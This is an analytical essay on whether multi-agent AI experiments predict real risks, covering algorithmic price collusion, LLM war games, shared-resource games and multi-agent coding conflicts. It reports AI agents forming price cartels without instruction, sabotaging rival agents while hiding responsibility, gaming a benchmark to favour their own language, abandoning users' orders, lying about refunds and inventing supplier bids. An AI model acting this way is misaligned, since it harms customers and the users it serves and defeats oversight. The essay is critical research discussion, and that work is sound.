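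Larger groups of agents should produce more failures simply because they contain more agents, and the objection is that size explains the whole increase. If an agent lies in 4% of tasks when it works alone, then in a group of ten agents that don't interact, at least one will lie about a third of the time (1 − 0.96^10). A study that found lying in a third of its ten-agent groups would therefore provide no evidence that interaction makes agents lie more. A rate of 60% would be well above what group size explains and would seriously weaken the objection.

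The most sweeping form of the objection can't be right, because some failures, such as forming a cartel, require more than one agent by definition. A careful objector would say instead that each agent already has the tendency to join a cartel, and that a tester can find it by writing the rival's messages by hand. This version is harder to refute, because it allows for interaction and claims only that single-agent tests would have given enough warning. The letter-picking result is the kind that would count against it, because the population was biased as a group though its members were unbiased alone. However, that bias was only a preference for one letter over another, which harms nobody.

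Correlated failures fit the objection better than they fit the multi-agent label, because copies of one model can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. Testing one copy might reveal the mistake, and only the size of the loss would depend on the number of copies.

If the careful version of this argument is right, developers can keep testing models one at a time, with scripted partners where necessary, and spend little on large simulations. If it is wrong, a model could pass all of those tests and still be dangerous when it interacts with other agents.

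## Collusion: do pricing simulations predict real markets?

Price collusion is a good place to test these objections because economists have studied it with theory, simulations and data from a real market. They ask whether pricing programs can keep prices high without being told to and without communicating with one another. If they can, customers pay more and, in most countries, nobody has broken the law. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, and there is no agreement to find when programs keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion.

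### How a price war holds prices up

Economists usually study the problem with the repeated Bertrand game. In each round, the same sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers favour the cheaper seller. Suppose two bakeries compete on the same street. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns $40. If only one charges the low price, it earns $180 and the other earns $10. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the low price earns a bakery more on any single day whatever the other does, so both charge it, which is the competitive outcome.

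The incentives change when the bakeries compete every day. A bakery that undercuts its rival earns an extra $80 on the first day. But if the rival then matches the low price, both earn $40 a day instead of $100. After two days of this price war, the bakery that started it has lost more than the $80 it gained. So both bakeries can keep the high price without an agreement, provided each notices a price cut quickly and cares enough about future days.

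Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain in this way, through reward and punishment. Prices can also be high because a seller hasn't discovered that a lower price would earn more. Customers are no better off in that case, but these high prices are less likely to last, since a smarter rival could exploit them.

The theory shows that high prices can survive, but not that they will appear. Low prices can survive too, because two bakeries that both charge the low price every day have no reason to change. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes a particular learning process will reach. Researchers have to run the learning process to find out.

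### What simple algorithms learned

The best-known attempt is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table of scores. A row stands for a pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, and a column stands for a price the algorithm could charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 scores. In every round the algorithm does four things:

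1. It finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest score in that row or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It collects its profit and sees what the rival charged, which tells it the next row.
4. It updates the one score it has just tried. In the main set-up, the new score is 85% of the old score plus 15% of a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the best score in the next row, reduced a little because it lies in the future.

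The bakery example shows how a rival's punishment lowers a score in the table. Suppose undercutting has a score of 2,000, the value of earning $100 a day for ever if each day counts for 5% less than the one before. The algorithm undercuts and earns $180, but this moves it to a row where the best score is only 1,800, because the rival charges the low price there. The new estimate is 180 + 0.95 × 1,800 = 1,890, and the score for undercutting falls to about 1,984. The algorithm therefore learns not to undercut again, even though that was its most profitable day.

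The random choices matter because the algorithm starts with no information about customers or rivals. Under the formula in the main set-up, about 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of zero means full competition, and one means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. If the bakeries averaged $91 a day, the index would be (91 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.85, which is also the average result in the main set-up, over 1,000 sessions. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and the average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

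High profits alone don't show collusion in the economists' sense, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms punished price cuts. Once a pair had settled, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering, which would not be expected if they were merely sliding back to their resting point.

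They also removed the conditions needed for punishment. Algorithms with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When the algorithms gave little weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%, and a gain of up to about 12% can come from rounding prices to the nearest permitted value. The study's internal validity is therefore very good. Memory and the threat of a price war cause most of the extra profit in this game with these algorithms.

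### Slow, clumsy and identical learners

The most obvious reason to doubt that these simulations predict real markets is how long the algorithms take to settle. With mid-range settings, pairs needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would take about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that firms can train their software in a simulator before they use it.

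Their own test of this second reply had mixed results. When they gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but a tenth of eight years is still almost ten months, during which costs and competitors would change. The drop also matters for the idea that developers can test agents one at a time against scripted partners, because observing one of these algorithms with a partner it knows is little help in predicting its first weeks with another.

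What looks like collusion may also just be bad learning. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning sellers restricted their output, which raises prices. But sellers with no memory and no concern for the future, which can't be using the threat of punishment, restricted it even more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later showed that the design of the algorithm affects how far prices rise. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from how the algorithms explore. Some try prices at random, while others work through them mechanically, for example because every untried price starts with an unrealistically high score. Calvano and colleagues maintain that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

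That defends the 2020 result, but the index alone can still be misleading. Bichler and colleagues ran a market with two copies of UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it hasn't tried much. Prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest permitted price, which would count as near-perfect collusion if only the price were measured. But UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use the rival's price, so it is hard to believe that a threat of retaliation kept prices high.

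The objection about identical learners seems to me the most serious of the three. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller half the other's costs, the profit gain fell only from 85% to 76%. But both sellers still used the same kind of algorithm, and they list mixed algorithms as an open question. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard algorithms in all 28 possible ways, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 markets were at or near the competitive level. The seven didn't include Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues used, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that learning algorithms don't collude as a rule. The outcome depends on which algorithms sellers use, and firms rarely disclose that.

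### German petrol stations

Hammond and colleagues' historical case of collusion, among German petrol stations, is valuable because it involved real customers and real money. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. German law requires every station to report its price changes immediately, so the researchers had an almost complete record of prices, but they had no list of which stations had bought the software.

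The team inferred which stations had adopted the software from their pricing behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the work shortly before publication. They say the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software.

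A station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that headquarters was encouraging or subsidising adoption, which shouldn't depend on who manages a particular station. This makes the comparison fairer, but it would still be biased if a brand promoted the software at the same time as another change that raised its margins.

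In the published version, margins (the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost) rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average increase from adoption at about 15%, and the increase in small markets where every station adopted at almost 40%. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% for those small markets in its notice of a later talk by Ershov. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the pattern has held up well. In an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. They also found that margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted.

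We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors as well. Two other findings in the draft also suggest weaker competition. Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as if it needed time to learn. Stations in those markets also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

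The second clue is weaker than it looks. The researchers used response time as one of the signs to identify adopters, so the finding that adopters respond faster partly follows from their method. The difference between responses to price cuts and price rises doesn't have this problem. It is consistent with punishment, but also with a simple rule to match any lower price nearby, which a programmer could have written from the start. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software spread.

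Margins can also rise without learned collusion. The draft cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise because firms choose pricing rules instead of prices. If sellers know that a rival's software will match any price cut, they gain little by cutting. The draft also cites work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, in which algorithms make correlated mistakes that push prices up. Another possibility is that many stations bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competitors share a supplier, the supplier's design could coordinate their prices without any program learning to cooperate with an independent rival. The researchers couldn't see which software each station used, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

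The time scale is another reason not to treat the petrol data as confirming Calvano's simulations. If a station changed its price ten times a day, the year before margins rose would contain 3,650 rounds, whereas the fastest-settling pairs in the simulations needed about 400,000. Real software may learn much more efficiently, and Clark and Ershov report that suppliers train it on past data first, but then it differs from the software that Calvano and colleagues tested. Margins did rise when competing stations all used algorithms, as the simulations suggested they could, but it is unknown whether they rose for the same reason as in the simulations.

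### Language models as sellers

A language model starts with whatever its training data contained about cartels and price wars instead of a table of scores to fill in, so the objection about learning time mostly disappears. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began this line of research with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether language-model agents would reach prices above the competitive level, whether they would do so without being told to collude, and what drove the behaviour.

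*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wording of the prompt changed how high prices went in that study, but that prices stayed above the competitive level under every wording tried. They also stayed above it when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality. Agents can also collude without fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms that sold several products divided the market by each specialising, without exchanging messages.

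Most of this work uses near-identical agents, as the work on Q-learning did. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the agents differ. Their agents, built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1, saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it, in its prompt, to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

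| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to market data than the other | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
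| Five patient agents | 3% |

Simulations that use copies of one model therefore exaggerate the danger if real sellers will have different aims, data or kinds of software. But mixing larger and smaller models made almost no difference. The larger model tended to set the high price, and the smaller one followed. A market in which every shop rents an agent from the same few companies could therefore stay collusive even if some shops pay for the premium version. The number of sellers also matters, but the effect is not steady, since three sellers did better than two.

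How a seller connects a model to the market may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues gave one kind of agent the full history of its own and its rival's prices and had it set a price every round. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even when the seller with the lower price took every customer. Another kind received a summary of its past results and, every 25 rounds, issued a set of probabilities from which ordinary software drew the prices. Pairs of these agents drifted towards the competitive price. The two kinds differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. The second kind is much cheaper to run, and a shop that sells low-value goods might choose it just to save money. An auditor who read only the prompt and the model's name could miss what determined the prices.

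In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a very high price while the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers. The first agent occasionally dropped its price for a while to make some profit. Both agents' prices stayed above cost but never settled, so a test for stable, matching prices would not detect this pattern. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for all of these results because of its legal meaning.

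Anthropic placed between three and eight Claude agents in a Bertrand game. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

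The first result is easy to interpret because the agents wrote down what they were doing. The second is harder to interpret because sellers with identical costs and products should also charge identical prices under perfect competition, just above cost. A cartel's prices would be higher, but Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were, or how many times it ran the game. Anthropic may well be right to call the outcome collusion, but the result is hard to compare with that of Keppo and colleagues, whose five sellers barely stayed above the competitive price.

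Agents that talk about colluding don't always gain from it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested this outside pricing, in tasks where a whole team should work towards one goal, such as sharing out software jobs or scheduling hospital patients. They gave two randomly chosen team members a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others, and compared the results with the same tasks without the channel. Across 19 models, the channel raised the conversations' collusion scores, as graded by a language model, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. But the pair's advantage over the rest of the team didn't reliably increase. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would give.

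Even the increase in suspicious talk may be partly innocent. In one published example, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is good teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another way to communicate. They did find a gain in actions for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, after 50 runs, but they had picked it because it looked promising in the first round, and they call the result exploratory. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Many models can therefore collude against their team when instructed to, but the evidence that they do it unprompted is mostly about what they write.

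Other researchers study whether agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless to a monitor. If they can, any safeguard based on reading those messages would be less reliable.

### What field evidence exists, and what is missing

Companies have started to use language models in pricing. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Air Lines, which announced that generative AI would help set some of its domestic fares, and a small shop where Anthropic let Claude choose the prices. In January 2026 they wrote that such uses were too recent to have produced much public data. The October study by Bichler and colleagues is also a simulation. The agents that cooperated against instructions in the Hugging Face incident weren't setting prices, and the cartels in Vending Bench Arena had no real customers.

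The court cases can't show whether independent agents collude when left alone, because the accusation is that people used shared software to coordinate. By 2023 tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, claiming that it let landlords coordinate on higher prices. The US Department of Justice also brought a case, which Keppo and colleagues describe as aimed at the sharing of information between competitors. Their own experiment gives that theory some support, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data than the other.

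For now, it is reasonable to believe that pricing software can weaken competition in real markets, mainly because of the evidence from petrol stations. It is well established that language-model agents can do the same in games without being instructed to. Any estimate of how often they will do it in shops is close to a guess, because the result ranges from 22% to almost nothing depending on details that nobody has surveyed. One simple remedy is to tell agents explicitly not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions, so a forecast has to include whether sellers, who profit from high prices, would write them.

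A field study could narrow this down a lot if it had the date each seller switched to an agent, the agent's instructions, and the data it receives, all of which the German researchers lacked. Ideally, a supplier would introduce its agents in randomly chosen towns, so that the results wouldn't depend on which shops chose to buy them. If margins rose just as much for shops without local competitors, the likely explanation would be better forecasting. If margins rose only where all the competitors had agents, as with the petrol stations, the likely explanation would be weaker competition.

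To look for punishment, researchers could repeat Calvano's forced price cut in a real market. A shop that agreed to take part would lower a price on randomly chosen days, and the researchers would record how its rivals' agents responded. If a rival cut its price below the level that would earn it the most that day, then returned to the old high price, that would suggest punishment. A quick cut alone would be weak evidence, because competitive sellers also respond to cheaper rivals.

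The simulations themselves need to be tested with a forecast that could turn out wrong. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a copy of its market. Researchers could run the same kind of test with each town's actual agents, prompts and data feeds, and publish the predicted margins before the software goes into use. The simulations would pass if they correctly ranked the towns by margin increase, with the largest increases where two shops use similar agents and see each other's prices, and little change where five shops use different ones. If margins didn't change even in the two-shop towns, the simulations would have greatly overstated the risk.

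## Conflict: do war games and shared-resource games reveal real tendencies?

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. This definition is so broad that almost any experiment with agents whose goals partly differ will produce some conflict. Suppose two assistants divide a week's use of a shared van between their users. If they leave the van unused on Tuesday, when one user needed it, that counts as conflict, even if neither assistant is hostile and the loss is tiny.

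The definition also leaves out things that most people would call conflict. If one assistant grabs the van for all seven days and its user drives it every day, nobody can help the other user without taking a day from the first. The definition therefore doesn't count this as conflict, although it does count the wasted Tuesday. The serious worry about military or commercial agents is the narrower one that they will escalate or harm one another when they could have settled.

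### War games

Hammond and colleagues take their military example from Rivera and colleagues (2024), who put language models in charge of eight invented nations. Arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions, and all five models escalated in some form although peaceful options were available. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. It also doesn't show whether people would have done better.

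Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts by giving both a crisis scenario between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Later papers differ on how strong the result was. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study itself, which says model responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". In the study's wording, "significantly" describes the effect of changing the scenario, but Payne applies it to the difference between models and experts.

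Payne's own study is a much longer crisis simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

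In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, which stops short of using the weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the options in random order.

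| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two models, each reacting to the other | One model, answering alone |
| Length | About 16 turns on average | One question |
| Options | 30 | 5 |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers |
| Nuclear threats | All games had at least nuclear signalling | 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. With two players and about 16 turns, a game in Payne's study contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest could come from live rivalry or from Payne's game design. The two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap came from interaction.

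Payne's design gave the models several reasons to be aggressive. The games tracked territory, and each had a winner. Some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this "instruction" as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, called its unpredictability a tool. But the prompts don't fully explain the models' behavior. Each model played against a copy of itself, so each must have played the unpredictable leader at least once, yet GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

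GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. On a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight deadline games. The number of games is small, and Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, whether a tester judged GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive would have depended on which set of games they saw.

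Jensen and colleagues' larger study found similar instability. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis questions. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be role-playing, or even sound analysis, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

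This instability is a good reason not to quote a single rate as a model's "tendency to escalate". It is still a concern, because a real adviser's prompt would also name a country, describe the enemy's leader and perhaps mention a deadline. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more likely danger is bad advice. But one model giving bad advice to one government is a single-agent risk. For conflict between agents, Jensen's study is most useful for showing what models choose when no live rival is pushing them.

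### Shared resources

Economists have long used shared fisheries and pastures to study a slower kind of conflict, in which each user takes a little too much until nothing is left for anyone. Piatti and colleagues (2024) turned this into GovSim, a test in which language models fish in a lake, graze a common pasture or limit industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

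A group can destroy a shared resource through bad arithmetic as well as greed, so a collapse does not by itself show that the agents were greedy. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 40. Taking 12 tonnes each in the third month would require 60, so the boats empty the lake. An agent that slightly overestimated the growth rate could cause the same collapse as a selfish one.

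Under the broad definition, both collapses count as conflict. They need different remedies, though, because better models should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but won't necessarily share more. A simple control would be to let one agent manage the whole lake. If it also ran out of fish, much of the failure would have nothing to do with conflict. The 54% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how groups of people would do in the same game.

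Anthropic saw a faster collapse when it asked Claude agents to run jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Bad arithmetic is less likely to explain this collapse. Requesting more often helps an agent if the others don't do the same, and each agent apparently did what was best for its own job. But many real systems limit how often any one user can make requests, and the experiment only shows what happens without that safeguard.

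In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents, all copies of one model, could talk to one another, but they settled on the same strategy and broke their agreement at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Copies might be expected to share well if they used what Hofstadter called superrationality, where each player cooperates because it trusts its copies to make the same choice.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

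Anthropic's "turf war" experiment is closer to ordinary work than any of these games. The company based it on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, though it doesn't say how often that behaviour occurs. Three copies of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine. Each copy had orders to use a different language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic observed the copies over four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

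With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', sometimes while disguising who was responsible. Nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, when one agent locked the others out
- passivity, when all but one gave up
- truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to stop
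- not settled.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then apologised in notes to one another, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

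The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing this and making peace. Some truces also went against users' instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders. A company might welcome such a truce even if the customers whose orders were abandoned might object.

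The experiment is good evidence that agents tend toward sabotage in this setting, because they chose it without being told to. It is weaker evidence that interaction caused the sabotage. Anderson suspects that training may make agents overeager to finish their tasks, and an overeager agent might just as readily disable an automatic maintenance program that kept undoing its work. If so, developers could find the fault by testing a single agent with such a program. The agents also didn't know about one another, and many fights ended once they understood the situation, so a notice that said "two other agents are working here" might have prevented some of them.

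The differences between models are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that conflict decreases as models become more capable, because the models also differed in training. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

### Does competition breed conflict?

So far the question has been how agents with a fixed character act in difficult situations. Selection pressure is a different worry, because it could make agents more aggressive over time if aggressive ones win. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from competition. Two salespeople who want the same customer are competing, and selection begins when the company keeps the one who sold more and tells new recruits to copy that person.

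Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built a small model of this process. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. If everyone gives, everyone grows richer, but an agent that keeps its units while others give to it does better still. No two agents met twice, so no agent could return a favour directly, but the giver could see how its partner had treated others.

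After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game, and this repeated for 10 generations. Even though survival depended on wealth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations learned to cooperate by giving less to agents that had been stingy. They did better still when they could pay to punish stingy agents. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations made little progress, and GPT-4o populations became less and less trusting.

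Hammond and colleagues present this study under the heading "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", but that is true of only two of the three models. They also describe the Gemini populations as the least cooperative, whereas Vallinder and Hughes report that Gemini scored higher than GPT-4o. The same selection rule led to trust in one model and distrust in another, so selection for wealth doesn't have to produce selfish agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on which strategies the first agents happened to write.

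A researcher could isolate the effect of selection by repeating the game with survivors chosen at random. Removing the line in the prompt that tells agents the best half will survive would also help, because that line alone might change how they play. Only the written strategies evolved, not the models, so the experiment can't show what happens when competition shapes the models' training.

Vending-Bench Arena provides some evidence that training affects how agents treat competitors. According to Futurism, each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its rivals'. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training the models on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour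 disappeared in Opus 4.8, which had neither kind of training.

Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench test, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and that the other misconduct was gone. The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Fable 5, again lied to a supplier about a rival's offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the test while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

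This is better causal evidence than a correlation, because Anthropic changed the training and the behaviour changed with it. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, and either or both could have been responsible, so it is well short of a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways too. The behaviour later returned in Fable 5 and Opus 5, which supports Anthropic's explanation if those models had the suspect training again. If they didn't, its return counts against the explanation, because something else can produce the same behaviour.

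Even if Anthropic is right, the cause was a particular kind of training, not competition in general. When Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, although all three were competing in the same market. The cartels are also collusion rather than conflict, so only the threats, broken truces and attempts to control rivals are directly relevant to conflict.

Selecting models by performance could favor bad behavior outside the laboratory. On this test, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, while Opus 5 behaved badly and set a record. A developer that chose models only by these scores would have passed over Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8's honesty may not be why it earned less. Andon Labs suspects that it reasoned at such length that it kept filling its memory and forgetting things. When it reasoned less, it did much better, though still not as well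 as Opus 4.7.

### What would settle the question

A version of the turf war with three conditions could test whether agents treat a rival like any other obstacle. The agent would face live rivals in the first, a recording of rivals from an earlier run in the second, and an ordinary maintenance program that undid its work as often as the rivals did in the third. It would have the same powers and the same amount of time in each. If it turned to sabotage equally often in all three, tests of single agents would be enough to find the problem. If live rivals led to much more sabotage, the increase would be an interaction effect.

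Researchers should also run war games with human players under the same rules as the models, including the same deadlines and the same reward for winning territory. Jensen and colleagues also recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios. If experts in Payne's game also refused every concession, the game would be the likely cause of the models' refusals. Researchers should also include some crises in which a concession would get a better result, since a model's refusal to concede even then would be much more worrying.

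Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results. A developer could test this by training two copies of one model on the same business tasks, rewarding one for its profit and the other for its lead over its rivals. The developer would then put both in the turf war, which neither had seen in training. Anthropic could test its explanation of the vending results in a similar way, with four versions of one model: one with both kinds of suspect training, one with neither, and one with each kind alone.

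None of these experiments would show how often agents fight in ordinary use. To find out, Anthropic could go back to the deployment records that inspired the turf war experiment and count the cases in which agents with incompatible orders met in the same codebase, and the share in which one agent locked another out or damaged its work. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did this more often than Mythos 5 when they had similar powers, as the experiment predicts, then it measured a real difference between the models. If agents almost always stopped and asked a human, whichever model they used, then the experiment exaggerated the danger.

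## Miscoordination and private information: will better models outgrow these failures?

Agents that share a goal have little reason to obstruct one another, so when they fail to work together, the most likely cause is that they lack some skill. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, though they think it could still be dangerous in the near term. If they are right, evidence of miscoordination goes out of date quickly, and a 2023 model's failure is weak evidence about agents in use in late 2026.

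Private information is a harder case. A better model might share facts that a weaker one would withhold because it didn't realise they mattered. But an agent may also keep a secret because it is worth money, and more capable models might be better at keeping such secrets.

### Two drivers and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues' only case of miscoordination is their own driving experiment. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, training them further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned to follow American rules and pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to follow Indian rules and pull over to the left. The copies then drove separate cars on a simulated two-lane road while an ambulance approached from behind. GPT-4 Vision described each scene in words, and each copy chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. A test counted as a failure if conflicting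 moves blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed 31 of 40 tests, while a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed 2 of 40.

The training made this result almost inevitable. If both copies had followed their rules perfectly, one car would have gone right and the other left nearly every time. The 77.5% failure rate mostly measures how well the training worked, and does not show how often real agents have incompatible rules. The experiment also lacks an obvious control, a pair in which both copies had learned American rules, so some of the failures could have happened because the extra training made the models worse drivers.

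The experiment still shows that this kind of failure is possible. Each copy did roughly what its own rules required, so a tester who examined them separately could have passed both. Greater intelligence wouldn't have helped much, because when two conventions are equally good and the drivers can't talk, even a clever driver can't work out which side the other will choose. The driver needs information, such as a message or the name of the country. Most language-model agents can send messages, so this kind of failure should mainly occur when there is no time to talk or talking takes too many resources.

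The ordinary models probably did well because they were copies with the same tendencies. Uniformity can make many agents fail at once, but it also helps them coordinate.

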